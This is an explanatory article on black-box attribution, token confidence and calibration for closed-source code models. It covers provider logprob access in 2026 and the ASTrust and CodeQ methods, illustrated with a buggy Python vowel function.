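# Explaining Closed-Source Code Models Without Internal Access: Black-Box Attribution and Calibrated Confidence

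## What it means to explain a code model's output

A code model is a large language model (a neural network trained to continue text) that people use for programming. It can write code from a description or summarise existing code. Many code models are closed-source, meaning that the provider does not publish the weights (the learned numbers that determine the model's behaviour) and outsiders can reach the model only through the provider's interface. Explaining such a model's output means accounting for why it returned particular code for a particular prompt, using only what the interface returns. The motive is mostly practical. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen-Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer who receives generated code with no evidence about it can either trust it blindly or check all of it, which takes time.

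A small example, close to one that Vitale and colleagues use, makes the ideas concrete. A developer asks a model to write a Python function that returns the vowels in a string, and adds two requirements: "Ignore case" and "Return a sorted list". The model returns this:

```python
def vowels(s):
    return sorted(c for c in s if c in "aeiou")
```

The code looks fine but misses capital vowels. Given "Apple", it returns only the "e", because "A" is not in "aeiou". Replacing the second `s` with `s.lower()` would fix it.

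The developer might now ask which part of the prompt produced this code, how confident the model was in each part of the code, or whether the code is correct. People conflate these questions in conversation, but they need different evidence.

### How a model writes code, and what token confidence is

A code model generates text in tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words, or symbols such as brackets. At each step, the network computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Towards More Trustworthy and Interpretable LLMs for Code through Syntax-Grounded Explanations* (Palacio, Rodriguez-Cardenas et al., 2024) describes this process for code models. The software around the network then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable one, while sampling draws one at random in proportion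 to the probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text and the network computes new probabilities for the next position, so every choice depends on the prompt and all the tokens already generated.

Token confidence is the probability the model assigned to the token it output. Interfaces that report it often give its logarithm, the "logprob", which is zero when the probability is one and becomes more negative as the probability falls.

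Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model has generated `return sorted(c for c in s` and assigns 55% probability to ` if` and 40% to `.lower` as the next token. Greedy decoding picks ` if`, which introduces the bug. The model is then continuing a line that already contains the bug, and it may assign 99% to each remaining token it generates. High confidence late in a line is therefore weak evidence that the earlier tokens were correct.

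The gap between the top two candidates, 15 points here, is called margin confidence. The *TokenScope* paper (Esmaeili, 2026), which describes a tool for inspecting such numbers during code generation, treats margin confidence as a measure of local decisiveness rather than correctness.

Average confidence can hide a single uncertain token. If a line has twenty tokens, nineteen at 99% and one at 55%, its average confidence is about 97%. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) uses the term "token fragility" to mean that a program's uncertainty is concentrated in a few decisive tokens, and its method scores a program by its most uncertain tokens instead of the mean over all of them.

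### Attribution: which part of the prompt mattered

An attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it influenced a given output. Each scored part is called a feature. A feature can be as small as a token, but Vitale and colleagues argue that developers do not reason one token at a time and that larger units are more useful. Divided into larger units, the vowel prompt has three features: the task itself, "Ignore case" and "Return a sorted list". When the input is code, such as a function to be summarised, the features can be its statements.

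The usual way to score features without looking inside a model is perturbation, which means removing or replacing some features, running the model again and seeing what changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows that 26 explanation methods, several of them widely used, differ only in how they remove features, which model behaviour they measure, and how they turn the measurements into a score for each feature.

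A score has to be computed from a number, but a language model returns text. A value function supplies the number by assigning a value to the model's behaviour on each subset of the features. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) describes two ways to build one. If the model's probabilities are available, the explainer can compute the probability of the original output given the shortened prompt. If only text is available, the explainer has the model generate a new output from the shortened prompt and uses a value function called a comparator to measure how similar it is to the original.

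*LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) applies the probability version to code generation. The models turn building regulations into Python scripts, and the features are the words of the regulation. A word's score is positive if it raised the model's confidence in the target script and negative if it lowered it.

For the vowel function, suppose the explainer deletes "Return a sorted list" and the model now returns an unsorted list. A comparator might put the similarity to the original at 0.7, where identical code gets 1. The drop of 0.3 is the leave-one-out score of that requirement: the change in the value function when one feature goes and the others stay. (The Shapley value, a common alternative, averages a feature's contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added, which takes many more runs.)

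Now suppose the explainer deletes "Ignore case" instead. The original code did not ignore case anyway, so the model may well return the same program, and the comparator would then give the requirement a score of zero. But the model's confidence in ` if` might rise from 55% to 90%. That would mean the requirement had made `.lower` more likely, though not enough to change the output, and a value function built on probabilities would give it a negative score. Both scores are valid, because an attribution explains whatever the value function measures. Two sensible value functions can therefore give different answers about whether a requirement had any influence.

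### Why one answer does not stand in for another

A score of zero for "Ignore case" is possible whether the code is right or wrong. If the model had written `s.lower()` only because most vowel functions in its training data do so, deleting the requirement would still change nothing and the score would still be zero, but the code would be right. Vitale and colleagues note that when a score is negligible, the model may have ignored the requirement or may not have needed it. They ran no test cases on the generated code in their experiments, on the grounds that explaining an output is independent of whether it is correct.

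A model's confidence also does not establish whether its code is correct. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros et al., 2024) opens with a one-line completion from GPT-3.5 that has an average token confidence of 91% and a known bug. The study tested thousands of line completions, and only 52% of those with average token confidence above 90% passed their tests.

The evidence is mixed on whether a bug shows up as a dip in confidence at a few tokens, as it does in the invented numbers above. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) examines only the least confident tenth of the tokens in each program. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming problems with tests, confidence on these tokens was slightly higher in correct programs than in incorrect ones. On BigCodeBench, which has more realistic tasks, it was higher in the incorrect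 programs for two of the models, CodeLlama and QwenCoder. GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama are old models, so the exact rates may not carry over to current ones. But current models can still assign high confidence to a bug, because token confidence measures how likely a token is as a continuation of the text, and a common bug is a likely continuation.

There is also some evidence that a model's low confidence is not the best guide to where a programmer should look. In a study with 30 programmers, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) compares code completions without highlighting to completions that highlight either the tokens with the lowest probability or the tokens that a separate model expected programmers to edit. Highlighting the likely edits helped programmers work faster and make more targeted changes.

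Confidence and attribution also measure different things. A confidence of 99% in `sorted` could be due to the requirement to return a sorted list or to the model's habits, and distinguishing the two requires changing the prompt and checking whether the confidence changes. Attribution scores are often given as shares of a total. In one code-generation example from Vitale and colleagues, two features of the prompt account for more than 78% of the total, which is informative about the prompt but not about how close the model came to writing something else.

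### Faithfulness

Suppose the model writes `s.lower()` and, when the developer asks why, replies that the prompt said to ignore case. The reply sounds convincing, but it is misleading if the model would have written `s.lower()` without that instruction. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none. The paper gives the example of a judge who relies on one when predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. A code reviewer faces a similar but less serious risk if they skip checking the case requirement because the explanation says the model handled it.

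An explanation can be faithful even when the code is wrong. A faithful explanation of the buggy vowel function would show that "Ignore case" left the output unchanged, which is useful to know because the output is wrong.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers judge an explanation's faithfulness by proxies. These proxies rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary between tasks and models. Deleting a requirement and running the model again is one such proxy.

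### Three levels of access

How much an outsider can explain depends on what the provider lets them see. With full access, also called white-box access, they can read the model's weights, its activations (the intermediate values it computes while producing an output) and its gradients, which measure how the output would respond to tiny changes in the input. With probability access, they get the output text and probabilities for some of its tokens. With text-only access, they get just the text.

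The literature names levels of access inconsistently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes log-probabilities as "grey-box" access, along with limited views of the model's internals. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) likewise reserves "black box" for access to output alone. But in *Adapting in the Dark* (2026), even the "strict" black-box setting has an interface that returns a full set of probabilities and withholds only the raw scores behind them. A method advertised for black-box models may therefore not run on an interface that returns only text, which is worth checking before relying on it.

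In the vowel example, a developer with text-only access cannot see token confidence, so they cannot use any attribution method that relies on the closed model's own probabilities. They can still use the comparator, which needs only the old program and the new one. They can also test whether the code is correct without access to the model, by calling the function on "Apple" and checking the result.

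### Calibration

A developer who sees "80%" next to a piece of code will probably read it as an 80% chance that the code works. That reading is safe only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) illustrates this with a model that makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence, of which 80 should be correct.

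Calibration is a property of a large set of outputs, so a single output can't show it. The vowel function fails on "Apple" whatever confidence the model reported, and a calibrated model that reports 80% confidence for each of many functions will get about a fifth of them wrong.

Calibration also depends on what counts as correct. A model might be well calibrated about the next token, so that 80% of the tokens it gives an 80% probability are the ones the programmer wrote, and still be badly calibrated about whether the finished code passes its tests. Spiess and colleagues found that Codex, an early OpenAI code model, was well calibrated about the next token. For whole lines and functions, they found that confidence generally matched correctness poorly across the models they tested.

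A calibrated confidence score can still be unhelpful. GPT-3.5 solved about 72% of the problems in one benchmark that Spiess and colleagues used. Assigning 72% confidence to every solution would be perfectly calibrated on that benchmark, but it would not help a developer decide which solutions to check.

### The dispute

Researchers disagree about what should replace the missing internals of a closed model. Palacio and colleagues use the model's confidence as a proxy for its reasoning. Vitale and colleagues object that explanations built on confidence scores depend on how well the model is calibrated, and instead change the prompt and compare the outputs. *RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) queries the closed model only once and computes the attributions on a smaller open model, called a surrogate. This makes probabilities available again, but they come from the surrogate rather than the closed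 model.

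## What commercial interfaces return and which methods that excludes

An explanation method cannot run on an interface that withholds the information it needs from the model. Methods that look inside the network need the most access. Miglani, Yang and colleagues explain in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) that the gradient-based methods in Captum, an open-source explanation library from Meta, need the model's weights. One of these methods, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline prompt to the real prompt. Computing a gradient requires working backwards through the whole network, which is impossible through an interface that returns only answers.

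Commercial interfaces also rule out methods that read activations or attention weights, which measure how much the network draws on each earlier token when it processes a given position. Perturbation methods don't need the model's parameters, but they differ widely in what their value functions use. The table lists the main families.

| Method | What it must read | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
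| Gradient methods, such as integrated gradients | Gradients | Full access |
| Methods based on attention weights or activations | Values inside the network | Full access |
| Perturbation with a fixed target | The probability of a text that the explainer chooses | Probability access that also covers text the explainer supplies |
| Token-confidence displays | The probabilities of the tokens the model generated | Probability access |
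| Perturbation with a comparator | The text of each new output | Text-only access |
| The model's own account | The text of its explanation | Text-only access |
| Surrogate methods | The closed model's text, and the surrogate's probabilities or gradients | Text-only access to the closed model |

Token-confidence displays, such as Palacio and colleagues' ASTrust, work on any interface that reports logprobs for its output. Fixed-target perturbation usually does not work on a chat interface, even one that reports those logprobs.

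### Why probabilities of generated tokens are not enough

In Captum, the user can name a target string, and the value function is then the log probability of that string given the prompt. Write *y* for the target, which has *n* tokens, and *x_S* for the prompt with only the features in the set *S* left intact. The value is a sum over the target's tokens:

$$v(S) = \log p(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x_S, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

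The prompt changes from run to run, but the target text stays the same. In an example from Miglani and colleagues, the prompt says that Dave lives in Palm Coast, Florida, and is a lawyer, and ends with "His personal interests include". The target is "playing golf, hiking, and cooking." Captum replaces features with alternatives of the same kind, such as another city for Palm Coast, and records how the target's probability changes. Palm Coast scored about +1.08 for golf and −0.88 for hiking, so the city made golf more likely and hiking less likely. The method measures only the probability of the original target, even if the model might generate something else, such as sailing, when given a different city.

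When given a changed prompt, a chat interface generates a new answer and returns probabilities for the tokens of that answer rather than for those of the original answer.

The original vowel function contains the line `return sorted(c for c in s if c in "aeiou")`. When the explainer deletes "Return a sorted list", the model instead writes `return [c for c in s if c in "aeiou"]`. The two programs are identical up to the word `return`, so the reported probabilities up to that point are the ones the formula needs. At the next position the model generated a square bracket, but the interface may list `sorted` as an alternative, with a probability of 8%, for instance. The formula also needs the probability of the opening parenthesis after `return sorted` and of every later token in the original line. The interface doesn't return these probabilities because the model never processed that text, and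 the remaining ones it reports are for the new program.

Comparing the average confidence of the two programs does not show how much the deleted requirement had raised the probability of the original. If the original averaged 97% and the new one 99%, the model was only slightly more confident while writing the new program. The reported probabilities are useful when the changed prompt produces exactly the same program, because they then apply to the original program under the changed prompt. But removing the requirements that matter most tends to change the program.

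The list of alternatives is also short. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) surveyed commercial interfaces in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* and got between 5 and 20 alternatives per position, from vocabularies that typically contain tens of thousands of tokens or more. If `sorted` is missing from the list, we know only that its probability is no higher than the lowest one listed. Chauvin and colleagues, who were using logprobs for another purpose, filled such gaps with that lowest value. In an attribution, this would understate how far the probability had fallen, and the error would be worst for the most influential features.

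In principle, an explainer could avoid the problem by giving the model the original program up to each token in turn and looking up the program's next token in the list of alternatives. This takes 240 calls for a 30-token program and the eight possible subsets of three features. It also requires an interface that continues text supplied by the caller, as OpenAI's legacy Completions endpoint did (an endpoint is an address to which programs send requests). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's reference page, lists that endpoint as unsupported.

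A common standard would not help much either. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026) specifies a shared request format, based on OpenAI's, that any provider can adopt. Its logprobs option covers the tokens the model sampled, so a provider could implement it fully without letting users score a fixed target, which they would then have to do on a surrogate model.

### What the main providers return in late 2026

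OpenAI has generally not provided logprobs for its reasoning models, which generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. A poster in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces the restriction to o1-preview, the first of these models. Another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes the error message that a request normally triggers: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

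For a while, users could work around this. Those in the second thread got logprobs from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4, and the requests they printed in full had reasoning effort set to "none", which makes the model answer directly. The workaround was unreliable. In one user's tests, asking for two or more alternatives per position caused a server error on all of these models except GPT-5.1. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 had started returning 20 alternatives, while GPT-5.4 mini still failed. In a separate thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user found that the logprobs came back empty whenever the request also demanded output in a fixed data format.

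OpenAI has since restricted access to logprobs further. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 without logprobs or the "none" setting for reasoning effort, according to its *Changelog* (2026). For the wider family, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove logprob settings from a request unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting, which implies that they can still return logprobs when they don't reason. GPT-6.1 Sol lacks the setting.

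The newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, have no such exception. OpenAI released them on 17 November, and in *Using GPT-6.2* it tells developers to remove the logprob settings and change the reasoning setting from "none" to "low". OpenAI recommends Astra for demanding coding and Sol for everyday coding, so developers who follow its advice receive only text. They could still get token probabilities from GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off, but those would describe a different model running without reasoning.

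The evidence on Anthropic's Claude models covers only a compatibility layer, which lets programs written for OpenAI's interface call Claude instead. The Chinese edition of its documentation, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the logprobs field in responses as always empty. The English edition, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, adds that the layer silently ignores most unsupported fields. An explanation tool built for OpenAI's logprobs might therefore run on Claude without raising an error but receive no probabilities. This evidence does not show what Anthropic's own native interface returns.

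Google's developer post *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* shows how to request logprobs on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, with 1 to 20 alternatives per position. But users have had trouble getting them from recent models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reports that neither model returned logprobs on Vertex AI or Google AI Studio, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user reports that requests to the Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro previews had worked until that day, then failed with an error message that the model did not support logprobs.

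These are users' reports, which carry less weight than a provider's documentation, but they agree with one another and with older complaints. *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* recounts almost a year of trying to use the feature and describes it as coming and going between Google's two interfaces. Another thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, points out that the logprobs settings are missing from a newer Google interface. Anyone who builds an explanation tool on Gemini's token confidence should expect to have to replace it.

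Many commercial endpoints did not return logprobs even before these changes. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues sent a one-letter prompt to all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from more than 60 providers, where each endpoint is one model as served by one provider. Of the 710 that gave a valid response, 164 (23%) returned logprobs on request. These included all the available models from xAI and several from OpenAI, such as the GPT-4.1 series. They also included many open-weight models, such as Llama and Qwen, so the 23% is not an estimate for closed-source models. It also predates GPT-6.

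OpenAI's migration guides list the restriction without giving a reason, and the error messages from OpenAI and Google say only that the model does not support logprobs. J_Kvt asked Google whether the missing values were a bug or a decision. One poster on OpenAI's forum, who is outside the company, suspects that OpenAI already alters its logprobs to hide information about special tokens and gave up on the feature.

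Providers may have had a commercial motive for withdrawing logprobs, which reveal information about the model. Chauvin and colleagues cite earlier research that used logprobs to recover hidden prompts and to extract proprietary details, including the size of a model's internal representations and one of its layers. Such research would give a provider reason to be cautious, but it is not evidence of why any particular provider withdrew the feature.

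### Hidden reasoning

A reasoning model's code depends on both the prompt and the reasoning the model generated before writing the code. Outsiders often see none of that reasoning. In the Open Responses format, the interface can return it encrypted, so a program can send it back on the next turn but can't read it. Other interfaces provide a summary. Access also varies between interfaces from the same provider. According to an older edition of Anthropic's compatibility documentation, from when Claude Opus 4 was current, developers who want Claude's step-by-step reasoning should use the native interface because the compatibility layer omits it.

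Hidden reasoning would limit the usefulness of token confidence even if every interface reported it for the final answer. Suppose the model compares `s` and `s.lower()` in its hidden reasoning and chooses `s`. It may then write the function with 99% confidence in every token, just as it can after a bug earlier in a line. A developer would want to know about the earlier uncertainty, but it occurred in tokens they can't see.

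Hidden reasoning can also interfere with perturbation. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI discards the model's earlier reasoning when a program edits a previous part of the conversation, and warns that answers may get worse. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a requirement in the first of several messages mattered. Deleting it also removes the reasoning that followed, so either change could explain a difference in the new code. The developer can isolate the requirement's effect by also rerunning the original conversation without its earlier reasoning and comparing the two outputs. That comparison is fair, but it explains the rerun's output rather than the code the developer first received. Single-message prompts avoid the problem because they have no earlier reasoning to discard.

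### Unstable numbers and changing models

An interface that returns logprobs may return different values for the same request. Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks and found that the logprob of a given token fluctuated around an average. This happens because servers process many customers' requests together, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different hardware. Token sampling does not cause the variation, since it happens after the probabilities are computed.

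A small difference between two calls may therefore be noise. If the confidence in ` if` varies between 53% and 57% on identical requests (again, invented numbers), a single reading of 58% after deleting a requirement is no evidence that the requirement mattered. Chauvin and colleagues treat each returned logprob as one draw from a distribution. They send each request several times, average the results for each token and measure the gap between the two sets of averages. A permutation test then shuffles the readings between the two sets many times and counts how often the gap is at least as large. The same procedure would work for attributions, though it multiplies the number of calls.

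With text-only access, the noise appears as variation in the generated code. Developers used to reduce it by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. GPT-6 Astra and the GPT-6.2 models do not accept a custom temperature, so a comparator must handle programs that differ between runs of the same prompt. The later section on perturbation scores discusses how much this distorts attributions.

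The model may also change between runs. The name `chat-latest` refers to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it in August, October and November 2026. Other changes happen under names that look fixed. On 25 September, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI corrected a fault in how they processed images and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. According to an older copy of OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), in February the company rebuilt the software that runs GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex to make them about 40% faster, and stated that the weights were unchanged. The rebuild may still matter to an explainer, because serving software can shift logprobs.

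Developers usually protect against model changes by calling a dated snapshot, which keeps them on one version. But OpenAI lists only one snapshot for GPT-6 Astra, the undated `gpt-6-astra`.

Providers announced all of those changes. To look for unannounced ones, Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and flagged large, sudden shifts in the logprobs. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of them. The team contacted four providers, of which two did not reply and two declined to share details. All but three of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, and none were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. This is fairly weak evidence that closed models change without notice, at least among those that return logprobs. The check costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with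 $146 and $332 for the two alternatives in the study, but it cannot run on a model that returns only text. For such a model, an explainer can at least collect the original and changed outputs close together in time, alternating between them so that a change in the model would affect both.

### Hidden context in coding products

In a coding product, unlike in the cases above, the developer often doesn't know what text went to the model. The product typically puts a system prompt (standing instructions from its maker) before the user's message and adds files retrieved from the project. It may also shorten the history of a long session. For example, OpenAI's Agents API runs agents inside a managed version of the software behind Codex, its coding agent. OpenAI handles "compaction", which condenses earlier context, and since 30 October has done so in the background by default. The text the model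 reads late in a session can therefore differ from what the user typed.

An attribution can only score features that the explainer can remove. Suppose a file in the developer's project instructs the model to treat all text as case-insensitive. When the developer deletes "Ignore case" from the vowel prompt, the model still writes `s.lower()`, so the requirement scores zero. The model followed the requirement, and may have done so only because the project file repeated it, but that file was outside the set of features.

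OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than earlier models to instructions in files such as `AGENTS.md`, which programmers use to describe a project's conventions, and strongly recommends checking these files for anything that might influence the model. It also suggests a prompt that has the model name the file and quote the instruction that made it stop or change course. The reply is the model's own account and could be wrong, but here the developer can test it by deleting the quoted instruction and running the task again.

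The developer can read and edit the project's files but may be unable to see the product's system prompt, which the maker can change at any time. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of Grok, xAI's model, with a modified system prompt. If the product retrieves files based on the wording of a request, deleting a requirement may also change which files it retrieves, and the resulting score then mixes the two effects.

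A developer can avoid most of this by calling the model directly and supplying all the context themselves. The attributions then cover everything the developer sent, but they may not hold inside the product, where other text surrounds the same request.

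## The case for explaining code through token confidence

The case for building explanations on logprobs, when an interface returns them, is that they come directly from the model, so nobody has to approximate them from outside, and that software can map them onto the grammar of code. A research group at William & Mary has built several methods on this idea.

In the paper on ASTrust, one of these methods, Palacio and colleagues argue that an explanation has to connect the model's reasoning to concepts programmers already understand. A benchmark score cannot do this, because it reduces thousands of predictions to one number. Token probabilities alone do it badly, because tokens are often fragments. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (Khati, Velasco et al., 2025) gives the example of a tokenizer that splits `readFile()` into `read`, `File` and other tokens, where a programmer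 sees one name.

Palacio and colleagues base explanations on the syntax of code rather than its meaning, because people interpret meaning in widely varying ways, which could lead to incorrect explanations, whereas a parser identifies an `if` statement mechanically. They add that programmers often describe what code does in terms of its syntax, as when they say that a function converts an array. A typical explanation would tell the developer that the model had low confidence in a parameter's type and may have chosen the wrong one.

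### How ASTrust maps confidence onto code

ASTrust (2024) grew out of ASTxplainer, which Palacio, Velasco and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures*. The core procedure is the same in both:

1. The tokenizer splits the code into tokens, and the model supplies a probability for each.
2. A parser called tree-sitter turns the code into an abstract syntax tree. The leaves of the tree are the smallest grammatical units, such as a keyword or a name, and the inner nodes are larger constructs, such as a whole `if` statement.
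3. ASTrust matches tokens to leaves by their position in the text. Several tokens can share a leaf, as when `flo` and `at` both belong to `float`.
4. Each inner node receives a summary of the token probabilities beneath it. The user can choose the mean, the median or the maximum, and the researchers chose the median for their own studies.
5. ASTrust groups the nodes into ten syntax categories: decisions, data structures, exceptions, iteration, functional programming, operators, testing, scope, data types and natural language. The last of these covers names, strings and comments.

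For a single snippet, ASTrust draws the tree and colours each node from red (low confidence) to blue (high). For a whole dataset, it reports one score per category.

The line `return sorted(c for c in s if c in "aeiou")` from the vowel function shows how steps 3 and 4 work, using invented probabilities. Suppose the model gave 98% each to `for`, `c` and `in`, 94% to `s`, 55% to `if`, and 99% to every token after that. Suppose also that the tokenizer splits `"aeiou"` into four tokens: the opening quotation mark, `ae`, `iou` and the closing quotation mark.

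| Node | Tokens beneath it | Mean | Median | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `for c in s` | 4 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| `if c in "aeiou"` | 7 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| `"aeiou"` | 4 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The bug entered when the model wrote `if` instead of `.lower`. With the median, the clause that begins with this mistake looks slightly safer than the clause before it. The mean puts the two in the right order, but 0.93 would still look blue on the tree. Only the minimum makes the problem obvious, and Palacio and colleagues do not list it as an option. A developer could still find the 55% on the leaf for `if`, provided the display includes leaves.

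The choice between mean and median also matters in the ASTrust paper's example, where the leaves of a function header's parameter list have probabilities of 0.07, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1. The paper gives the parameter list a confidence of 0.23, which is the mean, but its formal definition uses the median, which would be 0.1.

ASTrust requires different token probabilities for different uses. Explaining code that the model has just written requires the confidence of the generated tokens, which a closed interface with logprobs can supply. Drawing the complete tree also requires probabilities for the code in the prompt, and scoring a dataset requires them for code that human programmers wrote. Chat interfaces generally return neither. Palacio and colleagues excluded GPT-4 models because OpenAI's interface restricted access to the probabilities.

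They acknowledge that the validity of their explanations depends on calibration, and that they assume a token's probability is a reasonable proxy for the chance that the token is correct. To support this assumption, they cite earlier research that found code models well calibrated in code completion. Given what Spiess and colleagues found, this research is more reassuring about single tokens than about whole lines and functions.

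### What the ASTrust evaluation found

Palacio and colleagues scored twelve open models from the GPT-Neo, CodeGen and CodeParrot families, the largest with 2.7 billion parameters. The models' training data ended in 2021. To avoid testing them on code they had already seen, the researchers used Python code that programmers committed to popular GitHub projects during 2022. The scores for the weakest and strongest models were:

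| Category | GPT-Neo, 125 million parameters | CodeGen, 2 billion parameters, specialised in Python |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Exceptions | 0.43 | 0.90 |
| Functional programming | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| Testing | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Decisions | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Data types | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Operators | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| Iteration | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Data structures | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Natural language | 0.32 | 0.73 |

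Iteration scored well even for GPT-Neo, which learned mostly from ordinary text. The ASTxplainer paper suggests that this is because `for` and `while` have similar meanings in English and in code. Names, strings and comments were the hardest to predict. Only two of the twelve models scored above 0.6 on these elements, which was the threshold Palacio and colleagues set for acceptable confidence. They suspect that these elements need more context than the prompt contained, or that the training data was unbalanced, but they tested neither explanation.

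Training on code made a large difference. Of three CodeGen models of the same size, the one trained mostly on ordinary text had an overall score of 0.65, the one also trained on several programming languages scored 0.79, and the one trained further on additional Python scored 0.84. A CodeParrot model with 110 million parameters, trained on Python, scored 0.61, almost the same as a GPT-Neo model about 25 times its size.

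These scores measure how predictable the human-written code was to each model, not how often the model makes mistakes. If a programmer called a variable `count` and the model split its probability between `count`, `total` and `n`, the score for that name would be low even though any of the three would work. Low confidence in a name is therefore weaker evidence of a bug than low confidence in an operator, where usually only one choice is right.

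Palacio and colleagues also tried to validate the scores with a causal analysis. They estimated how the confidence in a construct affects the model's cross-entropy loss on a snippet, after controlling for features such as the snippet's length and complexity. For a snippet of *n* tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where *w_t* is the token that the programmer wrote at position *t*. Higher confidence mostly went with lower loss, and names had the largest effect, at −1.78 for the weakest model and −2.89 for the strongest. The researchers conclude that their explanations represent how models learn syntax, and that the result supports their assumption about calibration.

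The result is much weaker evidence than that, because the loss and the confidence scores come from the same probabilities. If a model gives higher probabilities to the names in a snippet, the loss automatically falls. A real test would compare confidence with something independent, such as whether generated code passes its tests.

### What programmers made of the displays

The ASTrust user study had 24 valid responses. Participants looked at four Python completions from a GPT-Neo model, each containing an error. One group saw no explanation, while the others saw the token probabilities in a row, a partial tree covering only the generated code, or the complete tree.

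| Response | Row of tokens | Partial tree | Complete tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visualisation was useful for explaining the model's behaviour | 57% | 42% | 50% |
| It was easy to read and use | 29% | 57% | 17% |
| It was unnecessarily complex | 42% | 14% | 67% |
| The model is highly reliable | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| The model is not reliable | 42% | 57% | 67% |

Palacio and colleagues conclude that participants viewed the trees most favourably. Participants found the partial tree clearly the easiest to read, but more of them found the plain row of tokens useful than either tree. With about six people per group, one person's answer changes a percentage by roughly 15 points, so none of these differences is reliable.

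The strongest result for the trees is that nobody who saw one called the model highly reliable, which was sensible because every example contained an error. But the study included no correct examples, so it can't rule out that the trees simply made people suspicious of all code. The probabilities seem to have helped with at least one specific bug, since a participant explained an error by pointing to an `=` sign with a probability of 0.0096.

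The ASTxplainer paper reports nearly the same percentages for usefulness, readability and complexity as the ASTrust paper, although it counts 40 responses. Its scores for the twelve models are identical. The two papers therefore probably describe the same evidence, rather than one replicating the other.

### CodeQ: which input tokens are enough

ASTrust shows where a model was confident but not which part of the input made it so. CodeQ, by Khati and colleagues, addresses this by looking for a rationale, a small set of earlier tokens that is enough for the model to make the same prediction. Its search method comes from *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Deng and colleagues, 2021), which defines the best rationale as the smallest such set. Checking every possible set would take too long, so the method builds one greedily, adding one token at a time.

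To explain the token *w_t*, the search starts with an empty set *r*. At each step it tries every earlier token that is not yet in the set and adds the one that makes *w_t* most probable:

$$r^{(k+1)} = r^{(k)} \cup \Big\{\arg\max_{j \notin r^{(k)}} P(w_t \mid w_{r^{(k)} \cup \{j\}})\Big\}$$

The search can stop when the model's top choice is the same as it was with the full context. In the vowel example, suppose the explainer wants to know why the model wrote `sorted`. Given only the word "sorted" from the requirement "Return a sorted list", the model might assign 30% to `sorted`, more than any other single token would produce. Adding `return` might raise this to 70% and make `sorted` the top choice. The rationale would then be those two tokens. (These numbers are also invented.)

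A rationale identifies sufficient tokens, whereas a leave-one-out score measures whether a feature was necessary. When a prompt contains the same request twice, either copy may be sufficient and neither necessary.

Models rarely see text with most of its words missing, so their predictions from such fragments can be erratic. Khati and colleagues therefore train the model further on inputs with randomly deleted tokens. This requires the model's weights, which rules out closed models, and the search for a rationale also requires probabilities for a token that the explainer chooses. The rationale describes the retrained copy, which may behave differently from the original.

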